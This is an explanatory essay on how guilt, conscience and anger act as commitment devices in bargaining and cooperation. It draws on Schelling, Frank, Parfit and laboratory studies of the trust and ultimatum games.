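# Binding moral dispositions as commitment devices in bargaining and cooperation

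## Why an agent that always recalculates can lose out

A binding moral disposition is a lasting trait that makes an agent keep a promise or refuse a deal even when doing so is against its interest at that moment. The usual examples are guilt at letting somebody down and anger at a stingy offer. A person who cannot bring himself to cheat gives up whatever he would have gained by cheating. But if other people know this about him, they may lend him money or go into business with him when they would avoid a calculating agent, one that always does whatever benefits it most at that moment. His disposition is then a commitment device, which is anything that makes someone certain or likely to act against their interest later, and so makes their promise or threat believable now. Signed contracts are also commitment devices, as hostages were in earlier centuries.

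### Schelling's paradox

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that in bargaining the power to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". In a short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he hit on this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory, and then saw it confirmed repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

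In his toy example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller knows this, so the seller has no reason to believe the buyer when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,001 the house would cost him $21,001 in all, more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. He has made his claim true by making his own options worse. The seller, who can see the bet, must take $16,000 or keep the house.

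Schelling warned that this can easily go wrong. If the seller does not see or understand the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The seller may commit to $19,000 first, and then the buyer must pay that or go without the house. If each commits before learning that the other has, there is no sale. The seller could also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

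Promises need binding as much as threats do. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. This right helps a corporation borrow, since few people would lend to a firm that nobody could sue. Schelling's hardest case is a kidnapper who would like to let his victim go. The victim would gladly swear silence, but both know that a freed victim has every reason to talk. One way out is for the victim to give the kidnapper material for blackmail, by confessing to something or, failing that, by doing something compromising in front of him. *Virtue is a grace*, an article in Prospect magazine, objects that few victims have anything as awful as a kidnapping to confess to. It adds that everyday commitment problems are easier because people's emotions commit them.

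Schelling partly anticipated this. He remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, and that truly vengeful people find it easiest to appear vengeful. The economist Robert Frank developed this idea into a theory in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). In his model, people's tastes develop because they help solve problems in which people must commit themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. Blushing may expose and embarrass a liar, but a person known to blush has an advantage in deals that require trust.

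### The trust game

Two small games illustrate that advantage with numbers. In the trust game, a trustor has 3 euros and either keeps them or gives them all to a trustee. The money doubles if he gives it, so the trustee then has 6 euros and chooses whether to return 0, 2, 4 or 6. Nobody can force her to return anything, and the two will never meet again.

Game theorists use backward induction to work out what calculating players will do here. They start with the choice a player will make at the last decision in the game, then go back one step and assume that whoever decides there has foreseen that choice. In the trust game, the trustee decides last. She can finish with 6, 4, 2 or 0, so a calculating trustee chooses 6. The trustor foresees that he would get nothing back, so he keeps his 3 and the trustee gets 0.

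Both would do better if she returned 4, since the trustor would have 4 instead of 3 and she would have 2 instead of 0. (No other amount works, because a return of 2 would leave him with less than he began with and a return of 6 would leave her with nothing.) She would willingly promise him the 4 beforehand, but her promise is cheap talk, a statement she can make freely and that binds nobody. When the money arrives, she will choose between keeping 6 and keeping 2 as if she had promised nothing, and the trustor knows this.

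Now suppose she is bound to return 4 and he knows it. Backward induction then starts from a different last step. The trustor compares 3 with 4, hands the money over, and she ends up with 2. Returning the money still costs her 4 euros when she does it. She gains from being someone who will return it only because this changes what the trustor does earlier. A trustee who always recalculates makes no arithmetic mistake, but she loses out because the trustor can do the same calculation and foresee that she would keep the money.

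### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 4 euros, in whole euros. If she accepts, he keeps the rest, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A calculating responder accepts an offer of 1 euro because refusing would leave her with nothing. If offered 0, she gets nothing either way, so she may accept or refuse. The proposer therefore offers 0 if he expects her to accept it and 1 if he doesn't, which leaves her with at most 1 euro and him with at least 3.

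A responder does better if he is bound to refuse anything below 2 and the proposer knows it. The proposer would now get nothing by offering 1, so he offers 2 and keeps 2. A responder bound to refuse anything below 3 would do better still, because the proposer would rather keep 1 than get nothing. The most profitable demand is the highest one that still leaves the proposer something to gain, whether or not the split is fair.

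In the trust game, the trustee's commitment turns 3 euros into 6, and both players profit. In the ultimatum game, the total stays at 4 euros, so whatever the responder gains from commitment, the proposer loses. If players can choose whom they deal with, a trustor will seek out a bound trustee, while a proposer will look for a responder who accepts low offers. So a reputation for integrity can attract partners to a trustee, but a reputation for pride would drive them away from a responder.

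The table shows how many euros each player ends up with, including when the trustor or proposer doesn't realize that the other player is a bound agent.

| The trustee or responder is ... | Trust game (trustor, trustee) | Ultimatum game (proposer, responder) |
|---|---|---|
| calculating, and the other player knows it | 3, 0 | 4, 0 or 3, 1 |
| bound, and the other player knows it | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| bound, but the other player thinks her calculating | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

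### The prisoner's dilemma

The third game is the prisoner's dilemma, the one researchers on cooperation have used most. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In this version, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 (other gets 4) | 0 (other gets 6) |
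| You defect | 6 (other gets 0) | 2 (other gets 2) |

Defecting brings a player 6 instead of 4 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two calculating agents therefore both defect and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get by cooperating.

If the players move in turn, the prisoner's dilemma becomes much like the trust game. The second player will take 6 over 4 if the first cooperates, so the first, foreseeing this, defects. Schelling discussed a similar game in his essay and noted that when players move in turn, only one needs to be able to bind himself, since the other can then go first. When they move at the same time, both must be able to. Committing to cooperate with everyone is useless here, because a player known to do so invites the other to defect and collect 6. The useful disposition is to cooperate only with those who will cooperate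 in return. Two agents who recognise this disposition in each other get 4 each, while two calculating agents get 2 each.

### Money and what people care about

All of these figures are material payoffs, meaning what an agent gains in money, resources or fitness (in biology, success in leaving offspring). Subjective utility is what the agent cares about, which may include guilt, anger or fairness. Suppose the trustee would feel as bad about returning less than 4 euros as about losing 5. Keeping all 6 is then worth 1 to her, and returning 4 leaves her with 2, so she returns 4. She is acting on her preferences, though an observer who counted only euros would call her irrational. Giving weight to something other than money can still leave her with more money, because of the move the trustor makes before hers.

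Not everyone would say that such a person has a commitment device. Fessler and Quintelier's *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* distinguishes subjective commitment, where the cost of backing out is internal and mostly emotional, from objective commitment, where the agent has taken a step that attaches an outside cost to backing out. It reserves the term "commitment device" for deliberate actions, such as putting savings into an account with a penalty for early withdrawal. Fessler and Quintelier exclude emotions because calling them devices means splitting a person into a strategist and a creature with feelings whom the strategist manipulates. This objection is fair if we imagine Schelling's house buyer deciding to become stubborn, but it has less force when nobody chooses the trait. If guilt spread because people who felt it prospered, it came from selection rather than from anyone's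 strategy. The wider usage, in which a trait counts as a commitment device if it makes a later costly act likely, suits the question here.

### Other reasons to cooperate

Many promises would be kept without a binding disposition. The simplest alternative is repetition. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with probability *p* of another round after each one. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth 4/(1 − *p*) on average. Defecting now brings 6 at once and 2 in every later round, for an average total of 6 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is worth at least as much when *p* is ½ or more, so a calculating agent will cooperate only as long as another round is at least that likely.

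Some theorists hold that repetition also explains kindness between strangers, because most dealings recur and people never learned to treat the rare one-off differently. But laboratory subjects cooperate more when another round is more likely, so they can evidently tell the difference. Repeated dealings may also count for little when the stakes are unusually high. Two neighbours may meet daily yet have only one occasion in their lives on which either could ruin or rescue the other.

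Kinship can favour cooperation because relatives share genes. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma above costs 2 and gives the other player 4, so *r* must exceed ½, and full siblings are exactly at that threshold. Even close relatedness may not be enough if relatives are also one another's main competitors, since each one's gain is then another's loss. Kinship could make a trustee generous, but it could hardly make a responder turn down 1 euro out of 4, because her refusal leaves both players poorer.

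Reputation is the alternative that is hardest to distinguish from a disposition. If word gets around, a trustee may return the 4 euros out of calculation, to encourage future trustors. Schelling treated a pledged reputation as a commitment of this kind and observed that it needs publicity, because a negotiator cannot stake his reputation on a position if nobody will learn whether he held to it. Fessler and Quintelier likewise class the loss of reputation as an outside penalty, and would not call a man subjectively committed if he keeps his word only because others will praise him. A record of past dealings can also help people find out who is bound, but it is hard to interpret because a calculating agent will keep its record clean for as long as the record is useful. The two kinds of agent behave differently in a last deal with a stranger that nobody will hear about, where the agent that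 cared about its reputation keeps 6 euros and the bound agent still returns 4.

### The two conditions

The advantage of a binding disposition depends on two conditions. The disposition must really bind, and others must be able to recognise it.

Binding is a matter of degree. The trustee whose guilt is equivalent to losing 5 euros is reliable when 6 euros are at stake. But if the trustor has 300 euros instead, which doubles to 600, the same guilt will not stop the trustee from keeping it all. A trustor who knows her well will trust her only with small sums.

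Recognition need not be perfect either, but how reliable it must be depends on the game. If the trustor thinks there is a probability *q* that the trustee is bound to return 4, and that otherwise she will return nothing, handing over the money brings him 4*q* on average. Keeping it leaves him with a certain 3, so he gains on average from trusting her only if *q* is above 75%. The threshold is much lower for a proposer choosing between offers of 1 and 2. An offer of 1 leaves him with 3 if the responder is calculating and nothing if she is bound to refuse it, so he does better on average by offering 2 once the chance that she is bound exceeds one in three.

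An outside cost is easier to show to others than a feeling. The house seller can read the buyer's bet, but a trustor has to guess whether the trustee's conscience binds her. Fessler and Quintelier conclude that signals of objective commitment are more reliable. A wrong guess can also benefit the trustee, who earns the most she can from the trust game, 6 euros, when she seems bound but is not.

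## How guilt and conscience make promises believable

A trustee's promise to return 4 euros becomes believable if she would feel guilty enough about breaking it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) treats emotions as a kind of guarantee that people will do what they say. Robert Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) is built around the same idea.

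### Guilt as a price on cheating

Frank gives the example of Smith, a fine cook who is hopeless at business, and Jones, who is good at business but can't cook. They could run a successful restaurant together, but each would have chances to cheat that the other would never detect. Smith could take kickbacks from food suppliers, and Jones could steal from the till. Two calculating partners would both cheat and end up worse off than if neither had. Partners who would feel too guilty to steal could run the restaurant honestly and make more money, provided they could identify each other beforehand.

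The trust game shows how much guilt this takes. Let *g* be the guilt the trustee would feel if she kept everything, measured as the sum she would pay to avoid feeling it. Cheating is then worth 6 − *g* to her and returning 4 is worth 2, so she keeps faith when

2 ≥ 6 − *g*, which means *g* ≥ 4.

If her *g* is exactly 4, the trustee is indifferent, and we can assume she keeps her word. A trustor who knows that the trustee's *g* is at least 4 will hand over the money.

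The trustee never incurs *g*, because she returns the money and has nothing to feel guilty about. A trustee with a *g* of 3 fares no better than one with no conscience, since the trustor expects both to cheat and keeps his money. This cutoff comes partly from the rule that she can return only 0, 2, 4 or 6. If she could return any amount, a trustee with a *g* of 3.50 could credibly promise 3.50, which is more than the trustor started with and leaves her 2.50.

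A fixed *g* also fails to deter cheating once the stakes are high enough, but guilt may grow with the harm. Suppose each euro by which the trustee falls short of her promise hurts her as much as losing γ euros of her own. If she withholds 4 promised euros, she gains 4 euros but feels guilt equivalent to losing 4γ euros, so she keeps her promise whenever γ is at least 1. The same holds if the sum is 400 euros.

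Frank thought guilt also helps people who have selfish reasons to be honest but are too impatient to act on them. Suppose cheating brings 4 euros today and an even chance of losing 10 euros' worth of business next year, and a man cares half as much about next year as about today. The expected loss of 5 euros feels like only 2.50 to him now, so he cheats. But if he would also feel guilty immediately, guilt equivalent to losing 2 euros is enough to stop him. A person with a modest conscience may therefore end up with a better reputation than someone who cares only about reputation.

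Feelings other than guilt could also secure a promise. Hirshleifer separated affections, such as benevolence, which depend on how well the other person does, from passions, such as gratitude, which depend on how the other person behaved. Benevolence is unlikely to secure a promise in the trust game because it would have to be very strong. If the trustee values each euro in the trustor's pocket at α euros of her own, returning 4 is worth 2 + 4α and keeping everything is worth 6, so α must be at least 1, which means she must care about a stranger's money at least as much as her own. Gratitude can secure the promise without this concern for strangers in general. If she feels warmly towards somebody who has just trusted her, and returning the money gives her a satisfaction worth 4 euros or more, she returns it.

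### Promises in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether real people have such a *g*. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran a one-shot trust game with students in Santa Barbara. If the trustor stayed out, each player got $5. If he went in, the trustee chose whether to roll a die. Not rolling gave her $14 and him nothing. Rolling gave her $10 and gave him $12, unless the die came up 1, in which case he got nothing. Rolling therefore cost her $4 and gained him $10 on average. He learned only his own payoff, so if he got nothing, he could not tell whether she had not rolled or had rolled a 1. This largely removes the fear of exposure as a motive for honesty.

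In some sessions the trustee could first send the trustor a nonbinding message in her own words. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which staying out paid each player $7, which made trusting less attractive. The table shows the share of trustees who chose to roll and the share at which trusting breaks even.

| Each player's payoff if the trustor stays out | Share rolling at which trusting breaks even | Rolled, no messages | Rolled, trustee could write | Rolled, among those who promised |
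|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 50% | 44% | 67% | 75% |
| $7 | 70% | 25% | 49% | 83% |

In both versions, trusting lost money on average without messages but made money after a promise. Trustors seemed to understand this, since 79% of those who received a promise chose to trust, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Messages from trustor to trustee did not make trustees more honest (39% rolled), so friendly contact alone does not explain the result.

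In Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation, *g* depends on what the other person expects. Let τ be the trustee's estimate of the probability the trustor assigns to her rolling. She then believes he expects 10τ dollars and that she will disappoint him by that amount if she doesn't roll. Her guilt from not rolling is 10γτ, where γ is her sensitivity to letting people down, so she rolls when 14 − 10γτ < 10, or γτ > 0.4. Suppose her γ is 0.6. If she thinks the trustor gives her an even chance of rolling, γτ is 0.3 and she keeps the money. If she promises to roll and then thinks he is 80% sure she will, γτ is 0.48 and she rolls. The promise changes her incentives by changing what she thinks he expects. A promise from a trustee with a γ of zero would be cheap talk.

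The beliefs that Charness and Dufwenberg measured fit the guilt-based account. In all five treatments, trustees who rolled gave higher estimates of what trustors expected of them than trustees who didn't. But honest people may assume that others expect honesty, in which case those beliefs don't cause them to roll.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of having made a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs, knowing that chance would later make one of them the decider, with the same choice between taking 14 (now in euros) for themselves and rolling the die. Most exchanged promises to roll. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the new partner did not know about the switch. Partners who had been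 promised a roll by someone else therefore expected it as much as those who had been promised one by the decider.

Deciders rolled in 69% of cases when they kept their partner and 54% when they were switched to a new one, although they thought the two groups of partners were about equally hopeful. If people keep promises in order not to disappoint expectations, the switch should have made no difference. Among deciders who had promised to roll, 73% did so when paired with the person they had promised. When paired with a stranger, 54% rolled if the stranger had received a promise from someone else and 52% if he had received none. The evidence is weaker than it would be from 768 independent decisions, because people within a session influenced one another, and Vanberg's main tests count each of the six sessions once. He also repeated the comparison between talking and not talking and found much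 the same effect as Charness and Dufwenberg, with rolling rising from 51% without talking to 74% with it.

Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. He added that this is compatible with guilt. The two explanations differ on whether the guilt comes from disappointing the other person or from breaching an obligation to him.

Later experiments indicate that people keep some promises to avoid disappointing the recipient. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) held the promise fixed and varied the recipient's expectations. After the recipient chose to trust the decider, both players learned whether a random device would let the decider perform with a probability of 5/6 or 1/6. Only the decider then learned whether she could perform. Deciders who could perform gave more when the recipient had been told the probability was high, and those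 who had made a promise accounted for most of the difference. Slightly less than half of the subjects showed no sensitivity to expectations. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that expectations influence people mainly when their own promise supports them, which would explain why Vanberg's deciders were not swayed by expectations that other people had raised.

Trustworthy people may simply be more likely to make promises, and the promise itself may do nothing. Ismayilov and Potters (2016), in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, found that trustees who had made a promise behaved better even when the trustor never received it. This could reflect a taste for consistency, but average cooperation was no lower in a control where trustees could communicate but not promise. Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, also withheld some promises, but found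 that only delivered ones had an effect. Promises that arrived after the trustor had chosen had a smaller effect.

Selection of this kind probably explains part of why 79% of promisors in Santa Barbara rolled but only 33% of other trustees did. It can't explain why trustees as a whole rolled more often when they could write, because Charness and Dufwenberg decided which sessions allowed messages. So promises seem to have some effect, though its size is uncertain and some of it may come from communication more generally. The effect also lasts, since communication raised cooperation in trust games by about half whether trustees acted at once or three weeks after giving their word.

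A trustor can most safely rely on a promise that the trustee made to him personally and knows he has received. He can't count on her feeling bound to him by a promise she made to someone else. Announcing high hopes can make her more honest only up to a point, because people become less generous once they find the other side's expectations unreasonable. The trustee's gender may also matter. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Guilt aversion and moral commitment*, report that aversion to disappointing others influenced men more than women, while moral commitment influenced women more.

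All of these studies infer guilt from choices. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, instead asked people what they felt, using a survey of 20 emotions after a trust game in which trustees had made non-binding promises. They then announced an unexpected second game and let trustees send a message before it began. The outcome of the first game predicted people's emotions, which in turn predicted who apologised and who trusted again. Because the survey came after the first game, it cannot show that the prospect of guilt had kept anybody honest. The results do suggest that guilt also pushes people who have broken a promise to repair the damage.

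### Trust from not looking

Most people would hesitate to rely again on a trustee who spent ten minutes calculating whether to keep her promise, even if she kept it. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this reaction in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In their game, a helper receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would lose by helping her partner this time. The loss is usually small and occasionally very large. She may open the envelope before deciding whether to help. The partner sees whether she opened it and whether she helped, then chooses whether to continue the relationship.

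An example with invented numbers shows why the envelope matters. Each time she helps, the helper gains 3 from the relationship. Nine times out of ten she also loses 1, and one time in ten she loses 12, for an average loss of 2.1. Her partner gains 2 when she helps and loses 30 when she lets him down. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, unless he leaves.

If she always looks, she refuses to help when she sees a 12, because helping would lose her 9 immediately and the rest of the relationship is worth at most 7.2 to her. Her partner then gains 2 nine times out of ten and loses 30 the tenth time, an average loss of 1.2 a round, so he does better to leave. If she never looks, he gains 2 every round and stays. She then nets 0.9 a round over an expected five rounds, or 4.5 in all. Looking would gain her 1.8 on average that round, but he would then leave.

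So she leaves the envelope shut, a choice she could reach from self-interest alone, without guilt. Her ignorance is the commitment device, because she can't refuse the burdensome favours if she doesn't know which they are. This works only if her partner can see that the envelope is shut. If she could peek in secret, help when it was easy and refuse when it was hard, the relationship would be worth about 6.4 to her, and a partner who suspected this would leave. The model also assumes that the relationship continues, so it does not by itself explain why anybody keeps a promise to a stranger they'll never meet again. A habit of not looking may carry over to such encounters, but that is an extra assumption.

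*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand, 2016) tested the central claim. Participants first decided whether to pay to help another person. In one experiment they could check the exact cost beforehand, and in a second the researchers timed their decisions. Another participant then decided how much money to entrust to them, knowing only what they had decided in some cases and also how they had decided in others.

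People were more likely to help without calculating when the observer would know how they had decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more than those who calculated before helping, and the uncalculating helpers did prove more trustworthy. But if people calculate less when somebody is watching, some of the uncalculating help is for show, and it remains informative only while most people doing it for show would have been trustworthy anyway.

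Hoffman and colleagues also offered their model as an explanation of why people cooperate on impulse, but whether people do so is in doubt. Among the many experiments that push people to decide intuitively, cooperation rises in the few that tell participants to rely on emotion over reason. Without those few, the overall effect disappears.

### Whether it is rational to keep the promise

A calculating agent would benefit from becoming someone who keeps promises. But suppose she has become one, the trustor has given her his 3 euros, and she now holds 6. Is it rational for her to return 4?

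The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. A passing stranger could drive him home, and Parfit promises a large reward on arrival. But Parfit always does what is best for himself, and he knows that once home he will gain nothing by paying. He can't lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away, so the stranger drives off. Parfit would have been better off if he were trustworthy, so the theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself implies that he should become trustworthy if he can. The same theory also implies that he would then act irrationally every time he paid a reward.

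Parfit saw no contradiction in this, and called it rational irrationality. In his other example, based on Schelling, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is sensible, but that does not make his ravings sensible. Similarly, it may be rational to acquire a conscience but irrational to act on it. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that if it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with other cooperators, it is rational to act on that disposition.

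Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises a difficulty at an earlier stage, when a person forms an intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can then change your mind without losing it. But you know now that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon, whether or not you got the money. Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention, because people can't intend to do what they know they will have no reason to do.

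A calculating trustee is in much the same position. She wants to intend to return the 4 euros but foresees that she won't have a reason to. Kavka ruled out tricks such as making side bets or hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. Upbringing or natural selection can do roughly what the hypnotist would, by giving people a conscience they didn't decide to have. The cases also differ in that drinking the toxin benefits nobody, whereas the trustor has relied on the trustee's word and will lose 3 euros if she breaks it. Someone who thinks this reliance gives her a reason to pay can hold that she should return the money and that you should not drink the toxin.

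Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended keeping to the plan. In his terms, a sophisticated chooser predicts what she will later want and picks only plans that her later self will carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it. The sophisticated trustee foresees that she would cheat, and ends up with 0 unless she can buy an outside device to bind herself. The resolute trustee ends up with 2. McClennen thought it odd to call the sophisticated trustee more rational when she does worse by her own standards. He was arguing against separability, the principle that a rational choice at any moment depends only on what can still happen from then on.

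The usual objection to the resolute trustee is that her argument no longer applies once she has the money. Being trustworthy got her the 6 euros, but she will not lose them by keeping them now. The plan as a whole was better than never being trusted, but never being trusted is no longer something she can choose. McClennen could answer that a person who found this convincing would never have received the money, and the critic can reply that she has received it. They disagree about whether to judge acts one at a time or whole plans, not about the payoffs, and the trust game can't settle which is correct. Parfit's side fits better with the ordinary idea that reasons concern what one can still affect, though it implies that perfectly rational people will sometimes be left in the desert.

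McClennen's argument also gives a trustee reason to return money in fewer cases than a conscience does. If the trustor hands his money to everybody, a plan to take it and return nothing would have worked, so a resolute chooser who cares only about money has no reason to return the 4 euros. A trustee who would feel guilty enough about keeping them still returns them.

If guilt is part of what the trustee cares about, she prefers to return the money when her *g* is 4 or more. The dispute still matters if someone offers her a free pill that abolishes guilt. A trustee for whom guilt is only an unpleasant feeling should take the pill and keep the 6 euros, while one who minds breaking her word, as Vanberg's deciders seemed to, would refuse it. The two behave identically when there is no pill, but a trustor who expects one to be available should hand his money only to the second.

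## How anger and a sense of fairness change the terms of a deal

A trustee profits from guilt because it convinces people that she will hand money over. A responder in the ultimatum game gains by convincing people that she would rather have nothing than accept a low offer, because even a selfish proposer then does best to offer her more. Economists have modelled two motives that could make her refuse: a dislike of having less than the proposer, and anger at how he has treated her.

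### A dislike of being behind

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed the standard model of inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game is offered *x* euros and the proposer would keep a larger sum, *y*. The responder values accepting at *x* − *a*(*y* − *x*), where *a* measures how much each euro of the gap bothers her. If she refuses, both get nothing, so refusing is worth 0.

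Let *s* be the share of the money he offers her. He keeps 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s*, and she accepts when

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which means *s* ≥ *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

With *a* = 2/3, the lowest share she accepts is 2/7, or about 29%. In the 4-euro game this is about 1.14 euros, so she refuses an offer of 1 and accepts an offer of 2. An offer of 1 would leave her 2 euros behind, so it is worth 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 to her.

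She gets an even split here only because the proposer has to offer whole euros. If he could offer cents, he would offer 1.15 euros and keep 2.85. He might still give her more if he disliked being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt's model also allows. Each euro he gives her reduces his lead by two, so he would split the money evenly if each euro of his lead bothered him more than losing 50 cents would.

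The threshold rises with *a*, to 40% when *a* is 2, but never reaches one half. So inequity aversion can't make a responder hold out for 3 of the 4 euros, although that demand would pay her best if the proposer knew about it. The threshold is also a share, so someone who refuses 1 euro out of 4 should refuse 100 out of 400. Real responders refuse less often when more money is at stake.

### How people play

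Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982 and found that some responders turn down money. According to Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), most proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the money, the even split is the most common offer, and responders reject offers below 20%. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers.

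These offers could come from generosity or from fear of a refusal. Forsythe and colleagues (1994) compared the ultimatum game with one in which the other player cannot refuse, and people gave away less in the second game. So fear seems to account for part of the 40%.

An example with invented numbers shows how a selfish proposer could arrive at such an offer without knowing whom he faces. Suppose he has 10 euros to split, and half of all responders would accept 2, three quarters would accept 3, 95% would accept 4 and everyone would accept 5. Offering 2 earns him 4 euros on average, offering 3 earns 5.25, offering 4 earns 5.70 and offering 5 earns 5, so he offers 4. A calculating responder who would have accepted 1 euro benefits from the others' willingness to refuse, because the proposer can't tell her apart from them and offers her 4 as well.

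How much unfairness people tolerate varies between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies and found lower offers in most of them than among students in rich countries. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered about a quarter on average and responders accepted almost everything. A later round included students at Emory University and people in rural Missouri, and the offer that earned a proposer the most was higher in those two American groups than in most of the others. Offers in a society tend to follow the one that earns the most there, so proposers seem to know roughly what others will accept. The differences are mostly of degree, and the idea of an unfair offer does not seem unique to rich countries.

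Chimpanzees may lack the sense of fairness that leads people to reject low offers. When Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) had chimpanzees play a simplified ultimatum game, responders accepted nearly any offer that included food. A proposer therefore had little reason to fear a refusal.

### Anger at the proposer

Inequity aversion concerns only who ends up with what, but responders also care how the offer came about. Sally Blount (1995) found that they refused unequal splits less often when a computer had generated them. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers only two options, one of which was to keep 8 of 10 units. When the alternative was an even split, 44% of responders refused the 8–2 offer, but only 9% refused it when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. Responders who minded only the gap between 8 and 2 would have treated the offer the same way in both cases.

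Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009) used a version of the ultimatum game in which a responder who refused lost her share, while the proposer kept his. Some people still refused, even though this made the outcome more unequal.

Anger explains this behaviour better. Some evolutionary psychologists think that anger evolved to bargain for better treatment, and that people usually get angry when someone seems to give their welfare too little weight. An offer from a computer, or from a proposer who had nothing better to offer, gives no sign of this. If refusals exist to change what proposers do, there is also no point in refusing a proposer who had no choice.

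In the working draft *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) model anger as dependent on expectations. In one of their games, the first player can share $20, keeping $7 and giving the second player $13, or he can grab. If he grabs, she can accept $3 and leave him $17, or punish him so that both get nothing.

Her frustration is the difference between what she expected and the best she can still get. If she expected him to share, her frustration is 13 − 3 = 10. Each dollar he receives lowers her utility by θ times her frustration, where θ measures how prone she is to anger. Accepting gives her a utility of 3 − θ × 10 × 17 and punishing gives her 0, so she punishes if θ is above 3/170, or about 0.018. If she expected him to grab, her frustration is zero and she takes the $3 however prone to anger she is.

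Making a threat can make it credible. Suppose one player tells another that she will punish him if he doesn't share. If she thinks he believes her, she expects him to share, and she will be angry enough to punish him if he doesn't. Charness and Dufwenberg gave a similar account of promises, in which a trustee's guilt depends on what she thinks the trustor expects of her. The threatener's anger depends instead on what she herself expects.

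Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 participants over 20 rounds, with a new partner each time. In half of the sessions, the second player could write to the first player before the first player chose. First players shared in 58% of rounds with messages and 41% without. When they didn't share, second players punished them about 30% of the time, with or without messages, so messages reduced the share of rounds in which both got nothing from about 18% to 13%. Messages raised second players' average earnings and lowered those of first players.

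Threats accounted for most of the messages' effect. In the basic game, first players shared after 66% of threats and 46% of other messages. When first players grabbed anyway, 43% of the second players who had threatened punished them, compared with 18% of those who had written something else. Second players chose whether to threaten, so hot-tempered people may simply have threatened more often. The pattern remained when the analysis allowed for differences between individuals, but people may still have threatened in the rounds when they already meant to punish.

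People were also less willing to act on anger when it cost them more. In the basic game without messages, second players punished 65% of grabs when punishing cost them $1 and only 8% when it cost $5. First players seemed to expect this, since 68% shared when punishing cost $1 and 8% when it cost $5.

### Showing anger

Anger can improve an offer only if the proposer learns of it before making the offer. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe a house seller who responds to a low bid by shouting and storming out. A buyer who thinks the seller has lost control may also believe that she would really give up the sale over the price.

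Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014), in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, tested whether an angry face raises offers in an online ultimatum game over one dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer read the responder's written demand for either 50% or 70% of the money and watched a short film clip of an actress posing as the responder, with either an angry or a neutral face. Proposers who read the demand for 70% offered more when she looked angry. Her expression made no difference when the demand was 50%, presumably because proposers already believed that a responder might refuse less than half.

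If an angry face only frightened proposers or made them want to please the responder, it should have raised offers in both cases. PsyPost's *Angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible* adds that the clip also worked when proposers were told that it showed a "typical responder" and not their own partner. That result is harder to reconcile with the theory, since a stranger's face reveals little about whether a proposer's own partner will refuse. The experiment also shows only that proposers believed the actress, not that angry faces are honest, because she was following instructions and had no money at stake.

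Some researchers think the angry face evolved because it makes a person look physically stronger. Zhang (2018) argues in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* that it conveys both strength and a readiness to carry out threats. Strength can hardly matter in an online game played for a dollar, but it could matter a great deal to a buyer in the same room as an angry seller.

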